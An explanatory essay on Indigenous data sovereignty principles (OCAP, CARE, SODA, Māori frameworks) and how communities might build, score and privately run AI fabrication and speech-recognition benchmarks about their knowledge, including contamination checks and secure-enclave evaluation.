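Under OCAP, a First Nation owns its information collectively, much as a person owns their personal information. It may seek control over every stage of research that affects it, and it must have access to data about itself wherever the data are held. Possession means physically holding the data. It is the most practical of the four demands because whoever has the file can copy it, regardless of the agreement. OCAP covers only First Nations. *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada* discusses the separate principles of the Métis, another Indigenous people in Canada.

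CARE is a response to FAIR, a 2016 set of rules for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), which promotes CARE, objects in its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* that such rules encourage more sharing "while ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". The group that wrote CARE still wanted people to follow both sets of rules, and its slogan in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) is "Be FAIR and CARE". The two conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Brown and colleagues point out that FAIR data don't have to be open, as long as the conditions of access are clear.

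The six Māori principles are rangatiratanga (authority), whakapapa (relationships), whanaungatanga (obligations), kotahitanga (collective benefit), manaakitanga (reciprocity) and kaitiakitanga (guardianship). Whakapapa is the word for genealogy, but here it also covers where data came from and why someone collected it. A test that followed this principle would record who supplied each question and why.

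The Saami Council based *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)* on CARE and adopted it at a meeting in Hetta, Finland. SODA gives its purpose as control over data that the Sámi "have been involved in producing", which is narrower than data about the Sámi. A test that an outsider wrote from old ethnographies without speaking to any Sámi might fall outside that purpose, although other parts of the decision refer more broadly to "their data".

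These statements are not laws, but they can bind a researcher if a university, funder or community makes them a condition of the work. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* proposes doing this through tribal research codes, which tribes write to govern research. A researcher who needs a tribe's permission to interview its elders has a strong reason to follow its code, but a company that downloads the interviews in another country may never have heard of it. Pursuit's *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* therefore calls on regulators to make principles like CARE and OCAP legally binding on AI systems that use Indigenous data.

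### The basis in the UN Declaration

Supporters of data sovereignty base their claim largely on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions, as well as their intellectual property over them. The article doesn't mention datasets, but extending it to them is a small step, because a list of questions and answers about a ceremony is a record of traditional knowledge.

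The Declaration is not a treaty, and its duties fall mainly on states, not on companies or researchers. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but have since endorsed it. Indigenous data networks from the same four countries later created CARE.

The Declaration is most useful here for the idea that a group can hold rights. Privacy law usually protects individuals, so it might protect an elder's name and voice without covering the ceremony the elder describes. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) noted that New Zealand had no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act did not recognise collective privacy. Māori can also appeal to the Treaty of Waitangi, which upholds their authority over taonga (treasured things). Many Māori now count data among these.

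### A hundred questions about a ceremony

Suppose a researcher pays five elders for 100 questions and answers about a ceremony. Each elder signs a consent form, and the researcher posts the file in a public repository so any developer can use it to test a model. A university ethics board might well approve this plan, but following the CARE principles would change most of it.

The researcher gets a publication, developers get a free test, and the elders get a fee. The rest of the community gets nothing, so the plan does not meet the CARE principle of collective benefit. Under CARE, institutions should support communities' own use and reuse of data, so the researcher would have to give the community a test it can run itself and the money to run it on next year's models. The community would also need the results in a form its teachers can use, such as a list of the claims that popular chatbots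 invent.

The principle of authority to control rules out the public repository. Five signatures may not be enough, because the ceremony may belong to a clan or a religious society, as among the Hopi. Whoever has authority under the community's own rules would have to agree before the interviews begin and decide which questions the researcher may ask. They would also need to be able to withdraw a question later, which isn't possible just by deleting a public file, because other people may already have copied it.

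Responsibility concerns how the researcher treats the people involved, both during the project and afterward. The researcher would report back to the community, train members to write and mark questions, and work in the community's language where the elders prefer it. Questions drafted in English and then translated could easily focus on the parts of a ceremony that interest outsiders.

On ethics, the community would judge the possible harms, including those from unplanned uses. A file written to detect invented details also describes the ceremony accurately. If a crawler collects the file, a later model may be able to give a true answer where it would otherwise have invented one or abstained. The project would then have reduced fabrication by disclosing restricted knowledge.

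The revised project might publish far fewer questions, perhaps about the parts of the ceremony that visitors may attend. The community could share other questions only with markers it chooses, and refuse to let anyone write down the rest. A researcher who needs 100 public questions should choose a different subject.

### Conditions attached to the data

Te Hiku Media, a charitable organisation set up by iwi in the far north of New Zealand, builds Māori language tools and has written its own licence for them. The licence uses the idea of kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, under which Te Hiku remains guardian of its tools and contributors remain guardians of the data they submit. According to Kukutai, the licence forbids surveillance, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text, among other uses. Anyone who wants to connect software to the tools must sign a legally binding agreement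 not to do these things.

Te Hiku's licence also includes an argument against open access. According to Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from a free public tool, while others can take full advantage. By the same reasoning, a public test of Māori knowledge would be worth more to a company with thousands of processors than to a hapū with little computing power.

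Local Contexts also tried licences. Only the rights holder can grant a licence, but researchers and institutions often own the copyright in recordings of a community's songs and stories, which leaves the community with nothing to license. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* explains that the organisation therefore developed labels, which a community can use without holding the copyright. For example, the Passamaquoddy tribe has applied labels to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the US Library of Congress.

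Local Contexts offers 20 labels for traditional knowledge and 10 for biological material and related data. A community can rewrite a label's title and description, and each customised label gets a permanent identifier that software can read. Only a confirmed community account can apply labels. A researcher can instead use a notice, a fixed statement that Indigenous people may have rights in the material. The researcher in the example could attach a notice on the first day, then wait for the community to choose its labels. Local Contexts says this may take a few weeks or a few months.

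Labels are flexible, but Local Contexts calls them "extra-legal", and Kukutai confirms that nobody can enforce them in court. They work best with a museum or library that wants to follow the community's rules but doesn't know what they are.

### When a scraper ignores the conditions

Labels and licences don't block scrapers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. A scraper may keep a page's text and discard the icon and link that carry the conditions of use. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes how a New Zealand government lab tries to prevent this by writing the Kaitiakitanga licence into the images, reports and videos themselves. This makes the conditions harder to lose by accident, but someone who doesn't care about them can still copy the content.

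A community has limited legal options against someone who scrapes its knowledge from the web. It can enforce a signed agreement against the person who signed it, but a scraper's operator has usually signed nothing. It can sue over copyright only if it holds the copyright and local law doesn't allow the copying. Some websites publish machine-readable signals that tell AI developers not to use their content. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) notes that whether these signals have any legal effect depends on the country. The Google researchers who cleaned up SimpleQA chose to respect them.

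OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition program released in September 2022, shows how little a community can do once a model has been trained on its language. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. This is only 0.2 per cent of the total but a great deal of recorded Māori. Members of the Papa Reo project responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023) quotes their main questions, which include who gave OpenAI access to the data and who gave it the right to release a product made from that data. Their complaint is about consent, and it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the Kaitiakitanga licence or ignored a label.

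A user of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, later proposed a remedy in *Māori language governance & removal*. The user, mmitchell, suggested working with Māori to clarify how people may use their data, then retraining Whisper without the Māori recordings. As someone pointed out in a reply, the request was on the page of an English-only version. Even on the right page, it would have depended on OpenAI agreeing to retrain the model, and people who had already downloaded the old version could have kept using it.

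Keeping data off the open web is therefore safer than attaching conditions to it. Āhau, a Māori company, lets families store their whakapapa encrypted on their own devices or on their kinship group's computer. Kukutai reports that the company has no servers that keep a record of it. Te Ao Māori News (2026) describes another Māori-led service, Te Pā Tūwatawata, which encrypts data in storage and in transit. Neither service can recover knowledge already in a training set.

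### Taiuru's framework

Karaitiana Taiuru, whose early tests of ChatGPT appear above, has proposed a framework for Māori communities to judge a whole AI system, called *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi* (roughly "a person, a puppet, a shadow"). According to Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026), it is meant to help iwi and other Māori groups assess whether a system fits tikanga (Māori customs and protocols) and upholds Māori data sovereignty. These groups would examine how the system's developers collect, store and use information, and whether Māori keep authority over knowledge that came from them. Waatea acknowledges using AI to write the article, so the article is a weak source for the framework's details.

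The questions in Taiuru's assessment are about governance, so a model could do well on them and still invent ancestors. A model might also describe a people accurately because its developer took their archive without asking, and would then do badly on the assessment. A community would therefore need both the assessment and a fabrication rate. It could put the same questions to whoever runs the test, because a benchmark also collects and stores the community's knowledge.

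### Accurate answers or silence

A fabrication test normally assumes that a correct answer is the best result, and some community members do want models to get things right. Dalton-Reedy (2026), in *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*, reports that Deaf advocates fear AI will misrepresent their language in hospitals and courts. Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the New Zealand Sign Language Board, asks whether the developers involved Deaf people and used the right signs. In RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), Kirikowhai Mikaere, who works for a group of iwi leaders, says Māori data sovereignty is "really not about restriction". There is also a good practical argument for correct answers, because if models don't answer questions about a people, users may turn to less reliable sources, such as the invented Cree word lists on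 Amazon.

For others, even a correct answer can be a loss. In Design Assembly's *Whose artificial intelligence?*, the writer feels grief on finding that ChatGPT can speak te reo Māori when many Māori can't, and wants to know who taught it. The technologist Amber Craig, quoted in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), argues that Māori should keep control of their data because giving it to companies that "don't care about us" takes its value away from Māori. Better accuracy would not resolve either objection, and for the Hopi religious societies, an accurate public account of a closed ceremony is worse still.

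These are the views of individuals and organisations, mostly about language, and nobody appears to have surveyed a community about which outcome it prefers for its ceremonies or descent lines. Many people probably want both, depending on the subject. A test can allow for this, but only with a different scoring rule from the penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. Under their rule, a correct answer earns 1 point however large the penalty for mistakes, so a model that has learned a restricted fact will score best by revealing it.

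The remedy is a further deduction, d, for any answer that gives details of a restricted subject:

value of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) − d

As before, p is the model's chance of being right and t is the confidence threshold. The first two terms never add up to more than 1, so if the deduction d is greater than 1, abstaining is always better than answering. The deduction applies whether a detail is true or false, so the community only has to name the restricted subjects.

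The community would sort its questions into open and restricted groups before testing begins, and report the two groups separately. In this made-up example, 60 questions are open and 40 are restricted.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions: correct | 40 | 15 |
| Open questions: fabricated | 15 | 3 |
| Open questions: abstained | 5 | 42 |
| Open score (correct minus fabricated) | 25 | 12 |
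| Restricted questions: gave details | 30 | 4 |
| Restricted questions: declined | 10 | 36 |

Model A is better on the open questions, although it fabricated answers to 25 per cent of all 60, against 5 per cent for Model B. Model B is much better on the restricted questions, declining 90 per cent of them. A single accuracy score for all 100 questions would reward Model A for every restricted question it answered correctly. But Model B's refusals may not reflect the restrictions at all, since it also abstained on 42 of the open questions. A model that follows the community's rules would answer the open questions and decline the restricted ones.

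### Who speaks for a divided community

Somebody has to decide which questions go in which group, and communities disagree. Te Hiku once accused the translation company Lionbridge of digital colonisation for seeking to work with te reo Māori. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru disputes this, noting that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest as a rival, though he also praises its work. He argues that te reo is an official language that belongs to no single iwi and that everyone should use it. Yet in the same post he calls automated Māori translation and voice recognition colonisation, whether the developer is Māori or not. If one expert sees merit in both positions, a vote is unlikely to settle the matter. His argument about a public language also doesn't automatically apply to a private family genealogy.

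None of the main statements rules out this disagreement. SODA gives authority to the Sámi people and "their representative institutions", but its main points don't name those institutions. Brown and colleagues want decisions made at the appropriate level, which could be an iwi, a hapū or another Māori group. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* counts more than 100 iwi, each with its own dialect and knowledge system, so a national Māori body would be a poor judge of one hapū's traditions. Local Contexts lets communities describe themselves and doesn't require government recognition. This protects peoples whom a state refuses to recognise, but it can't by itself settle a dispute between two bodies that claim to represent the same people.

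The rule for blocking a question can greatly affect how many are published. Suppose five clans review 100 questions, and each independently objects to one in ten. If any clan can veto publication, about 59 questions remain (100 × 0.9⁵). If it takes three of the five to block a question, about 99 remain. Clans with shared values would object to many of the same questions, so the gap would be smaller. A veto is the safer rule for publication, because a community can release a question later but can't withdraw one that is already public. A veto makes less sense for deciding whether an answer is correct, because it would let one clan erase another's version.

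### The case for open data

Researchers have good reasons to want open tests. Other people can repeat the results and find faults, as the auditors of SimpleQA did. Developers are more likely to run a free test, and a community's test can't improve a model whose developer never sees it. Public funders also increasingly expect openness. Under a Swedish government bill from 2020, research data should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" by 2026. *Open science in Sámi research* examines the dilemmas such expectations create for people who study Sámi communities.

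Both the Swedish wording and FAIR allow restrictions, so much depends on who decides what is "necessary". The researcher may be the right person to decide for a climate record, but usually doesn't know what harm disclosing a ceremony would do, and won't suffer that harm. Openness mostly benefits people outside the community, while the community bears most of the risk. This is a strong reason to give the community the final decision, even when that makes the research less useful to everyone else.

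Communities also have reasons to want some openness. Brown and colleagues report that New Zealand's universities can't track the Māori research data they hold, so Māori can't govern data that nobody knows exist. If the community agrees, a researcher with 100 questions about a ceremony could publish a record of who controls the questions, what subjects they cover and how to ask for access. The record would be findable, as FAIR requires, and the questions could stay with the elders.

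## Can a test be trusted if the community keeps it private?

If elders keep a test's questions private, outsiders have to take its scores partly on trust. The best-documented Indigenous test of this kind is Te Taumata, which Te Hiku Media built for the Māori language. It tests speech recognition, meaning whether a program correctly writes down what somebody said, so its scores don't measure how often models invent Māori traditions. But Te Hiku had to decide whether to publish its test, as would a community with a hundred questions about its ceremonies.

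### Why Te Hiku wrote its own test

FLEURS is a widely used public set of recordings in about a hundred languages, including Māori. Its text comes from FLoRes-101, a set of 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia that professionals translated into 101 languages. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a paper from Te Hiku for the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues assessed the Māori version as they would assess a language student. They found beginners' grammar and many misplaced macrons, the bars that mark long vowels. The translator had used *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy, for heavy traffic. The text mentions Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago. The recordings seemed to have only four speakers, two of whom had poor pronunciation.

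Duncan and colleagues give examples but don't count the errors. An audit by Google staff found related problems in other languages. Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* that FLEURS is mostly formal and encyclopedic, that its "Egyptian Arabic" is almost entirely Modern Standard Arabic, and that none of the text labelled Cantonese is identifiably Cantonese. Such problems were more common in languages with less institutional support. Researchers keep building on FLEURS. *Fleurs-SLU* (2025), a newer benchmark for speech understanding, includes 176 Māori test samples from it.

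Te Hiku made Te Taumata from its own radio archive and community recordings. Te Hiku considers Native Sound the most important part. It has four speakers born before 1930, who mainly learned Māori in homes without English influence. Other parts cover younger speakers, New Zealand English, and conversations that switch between the two languages.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
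| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

The comparison slightly overstates Te Taumata's advantage because its totals include English. Te Hiku chose eight of the speakers for their New Zealand English and 13 for bilingual conversation, which leaves about 16 for Māori alone, still four times as many as in FLEURS.

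### Better on one test and worse on the other

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the program got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Te Hiku's model went from 27 per cent to 10 per cent on its own benchmark. Over the same period, according to Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Te Hiku changed the model's design and increased its training audio from about 400 hours to 5,000, so the score can't show how much each change helped.

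As the model improved on Native Sound, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues suggest that this is because FLEURS has no speech like that in Native Sound, and they take it as further evidence that FLEURS doesn't suit their purpose. Errors in FLEURS could also have contributed. In one recording they quote, the speaker misreads five of the first 15 words. A program that transcribed those words exactly as spoken would have a word error rate of 33 per cent, while one that guessed the intended sentence would do better. Errors in a fabrication test's answer key can likewise lower the scores of the models that know most.

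A less flattering explanation is that the model may have adapted to the voices and topics of one region at the expense of others, because the training and test recordings come largely from the same archive. Te Hiku acknowledges that the benchmark leans towards the Māori of the far north. The newer model also did slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech, which Te Hiku accepted because Native Sound was its priority. FLEURS is also a reasonable guide for some languages. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compared it with a separate test in Finnish, Gujarati, Lingala and Shona, and the two ranked models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.94). Researchers could decide between these explanations by running other models on Te Taumata and checking the transcripts, but they would need Te Hiku's agreement.

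Te Hiku doesn't rely on the score alone. Leoni and colleagues describe a new version of the model that had a lower error rate but no longer handled a regional pronunciation. Many native speakers in the north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. The new version turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. This counted as only two errors among thousands of words, but the language specialists noticed it and the team held the model back. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English audio had caused the fault, and fixed it by adding about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic bilingual speech.

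### The refusal to share it

"We do not provide access to our own benchmark," Duncan and colleagues wrote on the form where NeurIPS asks whether others can reproduce a paper's results. They explained that they had designed it mainly for their language community and wanted to protect that community's sovereignty. Others working on Māori speech recognition can contact Te Hiku to collaborate.

Duncan and colleagues could find the faults in FLEURS because anyone can download it, but the refusal to release Te Taumata means nobody outside Te Hiku can examine it in the same way. They also gave no error bars, stating on the form that none would be suitable. Chance errors in individual words hardly matter across 89,277 words, but the Native Sound score depends on just four elders, and four others might have produced a noticeably different score.

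Te Hiku also has a stake in the result, since it built both the test and one of the models it compares with OpenAI's and Meta's. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) warn about commercial evaluators in a similar position, who supply a developer's training data and then rank its models on hidden questions. Even honest markers may prefer answers that resemble their own. To simulate this, Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge the results. GPT-4o was almost evenly split, choosing the copy trained on its own answers 407 times and the other 396 times. Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 489 times and the other 314 times.

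Bansal and Maini's experiment shows that the ranking depended on the judge, but it does not show which judge was biased. They conclude that both judges favoured their own copy, by 12.9 and 10.5 per cent, but both percentages come from the same gap of 93 votes between the judges, divided by different totals. The ranking's dependence on the judge is reason enough, in a private test, to disclose who marked the answers and whether those markers had worked on any of the models.

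Te Hiku does not appear to have published a new version of Te Taumata since 2024. Its speech recognition model is available under the Kaitiakitanga licence, and *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives its accuracy as 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech. The same article describes a researcher, Keegan, who has decided not to publicly release a Māori voice model and is discussing its guardianship with the Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa iwi. *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Te Hiku's Papa Reo project as a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities could create their own language tools.

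### What happens to published tests

Public tests often end up in training data unintentionally. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* reports that the speech collection it used included clips copied from FLEURS for seven languages. In Tajik, 181 of 200 FLEURS test clips used a sentence that was also in the training clips.

Some language models have memorised whole tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined models that had only been pretrained, and counted a test item as leaked if a model reproduced the complete question and its reference answer. By this strict rule, MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8 per cent of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1 per cent. Given one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the next ones in order.

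A model that has memorized a programming test gets a misleading score. If the test were about a ceremony, the model could also recite the elders' questions and answers to a stranger who had asked about something else. Restricted knowledge therefore needs what *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) calls private benchmarking, which keeps the test confidential and releases only the results.

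### Four ways to run a private test

| Arrangement | What leaves the community | Who could train on it | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model on the community's own computer | Nothing, if the computer is offline | Nobody | Which model file the community names, but not the questions or marks |
| Company's model, with marking at home | The questions | The company | Very little |
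| Trusted third party | The questions, and possibly the answers | The third party, and anyone it passes them to | That the test took place as described, if they trust the third party |
| Published sample, with the rest withheld | The sample and its answers | Anyone | The quality of the sample and the scores on it |

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A community can run the model on a computer with no internet connection, so the questions and the model's replies stay on that computer. The downloaded file also never changes, so the community can repeat the test on the same model years later. However, larger models need expensive hardware, and many people use chatbots whose weights aren't available. A teacher can't use a downloadable model's low fabrication rate to judge how often the chatbot on their phone invents traditions.

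To test a company's model, the community normally has to send its questions to the company's servers, where the company can read them. The community can keep the answer key private by grading the answers itself, but the questions still reveal information. For example, asking why the leader of a ceremony faces east reveals that the leader faces east. The community could hide its real questions among questions about invented ceremonies, as in PhantomBench, but this could spread false information about its traditions.

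A contract can reduce this risk. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate computer screens, says its private questions should be run on somebody else's model only if the operator gives an adequate guarantee not to train on them, look through them or keep them beyond temporary logs. But a community would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that contamination is hardest to study in closed models, whose training data are secret, and that its statistical signs can be weak.

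The company could also let evaluators test one version of the model and give customers another. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a developer may have a commercial reason to do this. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. They also mention ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles whose organisers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private set. A community could similarly send companies its less sensitive questions and use the others only with downloaded models. The two sets of scores wouldn't be directly comparable, because the questions would differ.

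A third party, such as a university or an evaluation institute, can confirm to outsiders that the test exists and that nobody dropped unfavorable results. However, involving a third party adds more people who might leak the questions, and community evaluators would still have to mark the replies.

### Testing inside a locked computer

A newer method lets the evaluator hide its questions from the company and the company hide its model from the evaluator. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used a secure enclave, which is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its operator can't read it. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint and approve the code, then send in the encrypted model and questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

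*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial, involving Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, that used a public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions. Trask and colleagues' pilot had to protect both the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions, which included safety prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute also contributed a private set of questions about harmful content in the Singaporean context, the closest the pilot came to testing local knowledge.

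The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running, and that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code. They found that the main obstacle was now the time people needed for legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power. A national institute has lawyers and engineers for this, but a hapū probably doesn't, so an organisation that many communities trust would have to do this work for it.

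An enclave also can't prevent the people who mark the model's replies from seeing restricted knowledge in them. In the main Google pilot, staff of an independent evaluation institute decrypted and marked the replies. For a test about a ceremony, only the community's own markers should be able to decrypt the replies.

### Publishing part of the test

Publishing a sample of the test lets outsiders judge whether the questions are clear and the answers reasonable, and can help detect whether a model was trained on the test. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, released 30 per cent of its cases and kept 70 per cent private. To find out what cheating would look like, the researchers added the public cases and their recommended answers to one system's prompt and gave another system further training on them. Both systems were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse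 on the private ones.

This check works best on a large test. With 100 questions divided in the same way, a model might fabricate answers to 3 of the 30 public questions (10 per cent) and 21 of the 70 private ones (30 per cent). Even that 20-point gap is only slightly wider than one that chance could easily explain.

A community would also have good reason to publish its least sensitive questions, which are probably the best documented and easiest for a model to answer. A model could therefore score higher on the public part even if its developer never used those questions. The community can allow for this by testing several models before publishing any questions and recording the usual gap between their scores on the two parts. If a later model has a much larger gap, its developer has probably used the published questions.

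### Is model B really better than model A?

Private tests tend to be small, which makes it harder to compare models. Suppose a community asks two models the same 100 private questions. Model A fabricates on 30 of them and model B on 20, with abstentions included in the 100. The 95 per cent intervals for their fabrication rates overlap, at 22 to 40 per cent for A and 13 to 29 per cent for B.

The two models answered the same 100 questions, so the community can compare them question by question. If they had answered different sets of 100 questions, a measured difference of 10 percentage points would mean that the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 points in A's favour to 22 in B's.

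| | B fabricated | B did not fabricate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fabricated | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A did not fabricate | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

On 80 questions, the models either both fabricated or both didn't, so those questions can't show which model is better. Of the other 20, A alone fabricated on 15 and B alone on 5. If the models were equally prone to fabricate, each of these 20 questions would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is

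p = 2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04

where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 questions out of 20. This is fairly good evidence that B fabricates less often on questions like these, though the size of its advantage is still uncertain, at roughly 1 to 19 percentage points.

Pairing helps because both models tend to fail on the same difficult questions. If their failures were unrelated, both models would fabricate on only about 6 of the same questions, A alone on 24, and B alone on 14, and p would be about 0.14.

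The result is also fragile. If a second community evaluator decided that one of A's 15 separate fabrications was a genuine local variant, p would rise to 0.06. Comparing many models also makes it more likely that some will differ by chance. Eight models make 28 pairs, and about one pair could differ this much even if all eight were equally good.

A leak could produce the same difference between A and B. Suppose B is otherwise no better than A, but its developer has trained it on a third of the questions and it now answers those correctly. It would still fabricate on 30 per cent of the remaining 67, or about 20. No statistical test on these totals can distinguish such a model from a better one, so it matters which arrangement the community used to run the test.

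The community can publish the four counts in the middle of the table (15, 15, 5 and 65) without revealing anything about the ceremony, and anyone can then repeat the calculation. Before testing begins, it can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file, made with a secret random string so that nobody can test guesses against it. If the community later admits an auditor, the auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has swapped the questions since.

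The marks are the hardest part for an outsider to check. The community could invite somebody it trusts, perhaps a speaker from a neighbouring people, to re-mark a random sample of replies on its premises, so that the questions stay private. If the visitor agreed with all 20 marks in a sample, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14 per cent. This check is weaker than those anyone can run on a public test, but much better than an unexplained score.
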